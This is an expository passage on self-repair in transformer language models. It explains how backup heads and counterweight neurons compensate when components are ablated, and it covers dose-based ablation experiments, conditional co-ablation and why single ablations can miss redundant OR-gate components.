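### Finding components that cover for each other

Whatever its cause, self-repair makes a single ablation hard to interpret. If a head has a large direct effect but a small total effect, other heads could be compensating when it is ablated, or later neurons could be cancelling most of its output when it isn't. Its backup heads are even easier to miss, since ablating them in the intact model may change almost nothing.

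Rushing and Nanda think ablation is still useful for finding the main components behind a behaviour. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when other parts replace some of their contribution. The ranking of less important components is less reliable, because other parts compensate for some of them more than for others.

Ablating several components together can reveal the ones that cover for each other. In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They used this interaction to search for backups by measuring how much more each head mattered once the name movers were ablated. This measure ranked the known backup heads above other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ablating each head in the intact model.

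The result depended on ablating the right heads first. Gong and colleagues repeated the search after ablating 16 other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets because they did similar damage at a similar depth. The AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. A researcher who doesn't already know which heads normally perform the task could therefore run many joint ablations without finding the backups.

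## Whether a network repairs itself or was already balanced

An ablation compares a network's output with and without a certain component. If the output changes less than expected, researchers often say that other components began compensating for the loss. But the comparison can't show what those components were doing before the removal, so at least two explanations fit the result.

On the recruitment account, backup components do little until the primary component fails, and then they take over. On the balance account, other components always partly cancel the primary component's effect, and they stop doing so when it is ablated. If ablating a head lowers the output by 0.3 logits instead of the expected 1.0, a backup may have added 0.7, or a component that was subtracting 0.7 may have stopped.

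Turning the component down gradually should help to show whether the network repairs itself or was already balanced. A backup that responds only to a failure would stay at its usual level until the signal had fallen far enough, and then rise. One that always responds in proportion to the signal would give a straight line on a graph of its contribution against the signal.

### Turning the signal down

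In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues ran this test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to say whether a statement was true. Each true statement ("The Eiffel Tower is in Paris") had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted ("The Eiffel Tower is in Rome"). The researchers used only pairs that a model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

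In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the signal. Giving these neurons the values they had on the partner statement cut the model's lead for the right verdict by 53% to 57%. Ahmad and colleagues call them the core, and they measure any change to a core neuron on a scale of doses. If a is the neuron's value on the present statement, m is the midpoint between that value and its value on the partner, and v is the value the researchers put in its place, the dose is

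λ = (v − m) / (a − m).

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. When the model reads the true statement, the doses are as follows.

| Value put in | Dose | Signal about the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | +1 | Intact |
| 5 | +½ | Half strength |
| 4 | 0 | None |
| 2 | −1 | Reversed |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | Reversed and doubled |

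On the false statement, zero ablation would give this neuron a dose of +2, which doubles its normal signal instead of removing it. Other common ablations also unintentionally vary the dose between prompts. The dose from mean ablation averages near zero if the data are balanced, but it reached 5.1 on some pairs. Resample ablation with prompts from the same task gives either +1, which changes nothing, or −1, with roughly equal probability. These differences in dose may explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda measured in self-repair.

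### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the network responded. They worked with directions, meaning units such as single neurons that add a fixed pattern to the residual stream, scaled by one number. A direction's contribution, E, is how far the lead for the right verdict falls when the direction takes the value it would have on the partner statement. A negative contribution means that the direction was working against the right verdict. Their law is

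E(λ) = own + γλ.

The "own" term is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal about the verdict, and the slope γ is how strongly the direction's contribution depends on the core. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal and loses it when the core does.

For one Mistral neuron, the fitted line has an own contribution of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. The neuron therefore lowers the lead by 0.79 when the core is intact and by 0.39 at dose 0, and has almost no effect at dose −1. A researcher who compared only the intact model with dose 0 would record a gain of 0.40 and might call it repair, even though the neuron never takes over the core's role.

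The researchers tested 81 directions that the core could influence, selected because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

### How straight the lines are

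Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions by running the models at +½ and −½. Half of the errors were below about 9% of the direction's full range of response. The lines explained from 65% of the variation in Mistral to 91% in Llama. Each line needed one value of the direction's own contribution for true statements and another for false ones, because with a shared value the predictions for Mistral were worse than a constant guess.

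These results count against a sharp threshold, but the responses do bend slightly, because interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the half doses better than the fitted line did. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of statements, so a component's average response could look nearly straight even if the component switched on at a different dose for each statement.

The slopes seem to depend on the trained weights. Without running the models, the researchers compared the pattern that a core neuron adds to the stream with the patterns each later direction responds to. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the models. The match doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative. It doesn't show which of the two accounts is right either, because a backup that switched on only after a failure would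 also need weights that detect the failure.

Ahmad and colleagues used GPT-2 Small and the sentences about Mary and John to test components that other researchers had chosen. The core was two of the three name movers, and a dose of −1 gave them the output they would have if the two names were swapped. Ten of the known heads were in later layers, where the change could reach them. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to the head that suppresses repeated words, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two heads hardly responded. The tenth had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers added the suppressing head to the core.

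But a negative slope doesn't always mean opposition. Five of the seven heads are known backups, and a backup that helps a little when the core is intact and more as the core weakens also has a negative slope. For those heads, a straight line makes a sudden switch unlikely but is consistent with gradual recruitment.

The law has been shown only for doses between +1 and −1, the range that natural statements produce. Beyond −1 the responses level off, and many counterweights began to support the right verdict only at those doses. The main experiment also covers only one task, with the answer read from a single token, and uses directions that the researchers picked for their readable vocabulary. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, but acknowledge they can't rule out components that respond only after an ablation.

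### Ablating again after the main heads are gone

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues published a method of searching for backups called conditional co-ablation. They score each head by the change in the model's output probabilities that ablating it causes after the primary heads are gone, minus the change it causes in the intact model.

This comparison raised the AUC for finding GPT-2 Small's known backups from 0.60 to 0.94. Using only the ablations done after removing the name movers gave 0.76, because that ranking also places highly the heads that already mattered before the removal. Despite the AUC of 0.94, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were known backups. In 11 of 12 further tests on four kinds of head, the score correlated positively with a separate measure of repair, but the average correlation across the 12 was only 0.12.

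Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that wake up, which is the recruitment account. Their score can't confirm this because it measures how much a head matters, not how much its output changes. A head could produce the same output throughout and matter more only because the name movers no longer supply the same information.

In another, more informative experiment, they scaled down the output of all three name movers in steps and measured both the size of the backups' output and the further loss from ablating a backup.

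| Share of name movers' output removed | Backup output relative to intact | Further loss from ablating a backup (logits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.04 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.11 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.15 | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold, which is hard to reconcile with backups that activate only after a failure. But the backups already favour the right name in the intact model, and their output grows, so they aren't simply opposing it less. The two studies fit together best if later components adjust continuously to the signal they receive, with some subtracting less and others adding more as the signal weakens.

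The two studies disagree about at least one head, head 6 in layer 10. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, this head's direct contribution to the right name rose from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope too close to zero to distinguish from no response. The difference in interventions may explain this. Exchanging the names changes which name the name movers copy, while zero ablation leaves no copied name. A head that responds to the absence of a copied name would react only to the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues also did not intervene on one of the three name movers.

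### Two estimates of normalization's share

The estimates of how much self-repair comes from normalization are percentages of different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that normalization offset perhaps 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5%.

Rushing and Nanda measured how much rescaling changed the correct token's whole logit and divided that by the ablated head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues asked how much of the change in one later direction's contribution could come from rescaling. In the earlier example, multiplying everything by 1.02 raised the whole logit by 0.2, but would raise a single contribution of 0.5 by only 0.01. The same rescaling can therefore account for a large share of Rushing and Nanda's measure and almost none of Ahmad and colleagues' measure.

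The 4.5% comes from a Qwen neuron that contributed −2.86 in the intact model. At the most extreme dose, −7, normalization multiplied contributions by 0.89. On its own, this would have changed the neuron's contribution by

(0.89 − 1) × (−2.86) = 0.31.

The contribution actually changed by 6.94, and 0.31 is 4.5% of that. In the natural range of doses, the share was never above 0.6%.

The interventions also affect normalization differently. An ablation usually shrinks the residual stream. A reversed dose adds an opposite signal, which at extreme doses is larger than the original and can make the stream grow. Ahmad and colleagues say their limit doesn't apply to deletion, so it doesn't correct the older figure of 30%.

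### Why a network would compensate at all

One possible answer is the iterative inference hypothesis, the idea that each layer improves on the prediction so far. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, traces the idea to 2017 and 2018 research on networks whose layers add to a running sum.

Suppose the evidence in a text justifies a logit of 10 for the right word, and a late layer adds 40% of whatever is still missing. If the earlier layers supply 8, the late layer adds 0.8, for a total of 8.8. If someone ablates a head that supplied 2 of those 8, the late layer adds 1.6, for a total of 7.6. The logit falls by 1.2 instead of 2, so the late layer compensates for part of the loss while following the same rule as before. Its contribution is positive throughout and grows linearly as the earlier signal weakens, much like that of GPT-2 Small's backup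 heads.

Rushing and Nanda found some support for the hypothesis by adding a head's output back into the same head's input. The more they added, the smaller the direct effect of one head in GPT-2 Medium became, as if the output included a signal that the task was already done. Other heads responded by doing more. When they gave the backup name movers the version of the stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups started copying the name.

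*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tested the hypothesis in another way, by running some of a trained model's layers repeatedly on the same internal state. This improved accuracy modestly but consistently without changing the weights, as one would expect if each layer refines the prediction. If each layer did one fixed step of a sequence, repeating some of them would more likely lower accuracy.

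*Is One Layer Enough?* also lists self-repair as evidence for iterative inference, but researchers use that hypothesis to explain self-repair, so self-repair can't independently support it. Rushing and Nanda also note that some behaviours depend on heads in several layers working in a fixed order, which is evidence against the hypothesis. The counterweights in the true-or-false task are another difficulty, because they lower the lead for the right verdict in the intact model. They might be correcting overconfidence, which would still reduce error, but the dose experiments didn't test this.

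### When either of two components is enough

Whichever account is right, compensation limits what researchers can learn by ablating one component at a time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a minimal example with two components, x and y, which each output 1 when they are on and 0 when someone ablates them. A later step computes

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

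where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 if x or y is on, so this is an OR gate. The table compares it with an AND gate, which needs both components, and with simple addition.

| Components on | OR | AND | Addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x and y | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR gate, ablating x or y alone doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that both are irrelevant. Ablating both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The paper built this gate into a tiny transformer with two attention heads, and none of its three automatic search methods identified both heads.

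The gate also shows that a component can become more important without being recruited. Ablating y has no effect while x is on but lowers the gate's output by 1 once x is removed, so conditional co-ablation would give y a high score even though y's own output is 1 the whole time.

Researchers can also start with both components off and restore one at a time. In the OR gate, restoring either component returns the output to 1, so this method reveals both. In the AND gate, restoring one leaves the output at 0, but ablating one while both are on changes it from 1 to 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds that removing signals fully recovers AND gates and restoring them fully recovers OR gates, while either method recovers addition. Using both methods therefore finds components that one alone would miss.

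GPT-2 Small's name movers and backups behave partly like an OR gate. Gong and colleagues found that ablating either group alone lowered the correct name's lead by about 0.3 logits, while ablating both groups, eleven heads in total, lowered it by 1.3. Testing every combination of eleven heads is infeasible because the model's 144 heads form about nine quadrillion such sets.

### Necessity, sufficiency and contribution

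If ablating a component destroys a behaviour, and the replacement value didn't cause the damage, then the component's normal output was necessary for that behaviour while the rest of the network was intact. If the behaviour survives, the component wasn't necessary, but it may still have been in use. The same problem arises when a model can rederive a deleted reasoning step. Gong and colleagues warn that an ablation can appear to remove a behaviour while other components keep it going.

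To show that a set of components is sufficient, researchers have to ablate everything else and check that the behaviour remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that the result depends on how finely they divide the network, which parts and token positions they ablate, what values they substitute, and whether they remove signals or restore them. A set of heads can therefore look sufficient under mean ablation but insufficient under zero ablation, which also deletes constant outputs.

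Contribution is harder to define than either. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, when it has a large direct effect and the network perfectly repairs its loss. An ablation alone can't settle this, because the credit depends on the order of removal. In the OR gate, x gets no credit if a researcher removes it first and all of it if they remove it second. Averaging over both orders gives x and y half each, and some methods for scoring neurons average over many combinations in this way. But averaging also gives each component of the AND gate half, even though the AND gate fails after losing one component and the OR gate doesn't. A researcher therefore can't tell from a component's average contribution whether the network can do without it.
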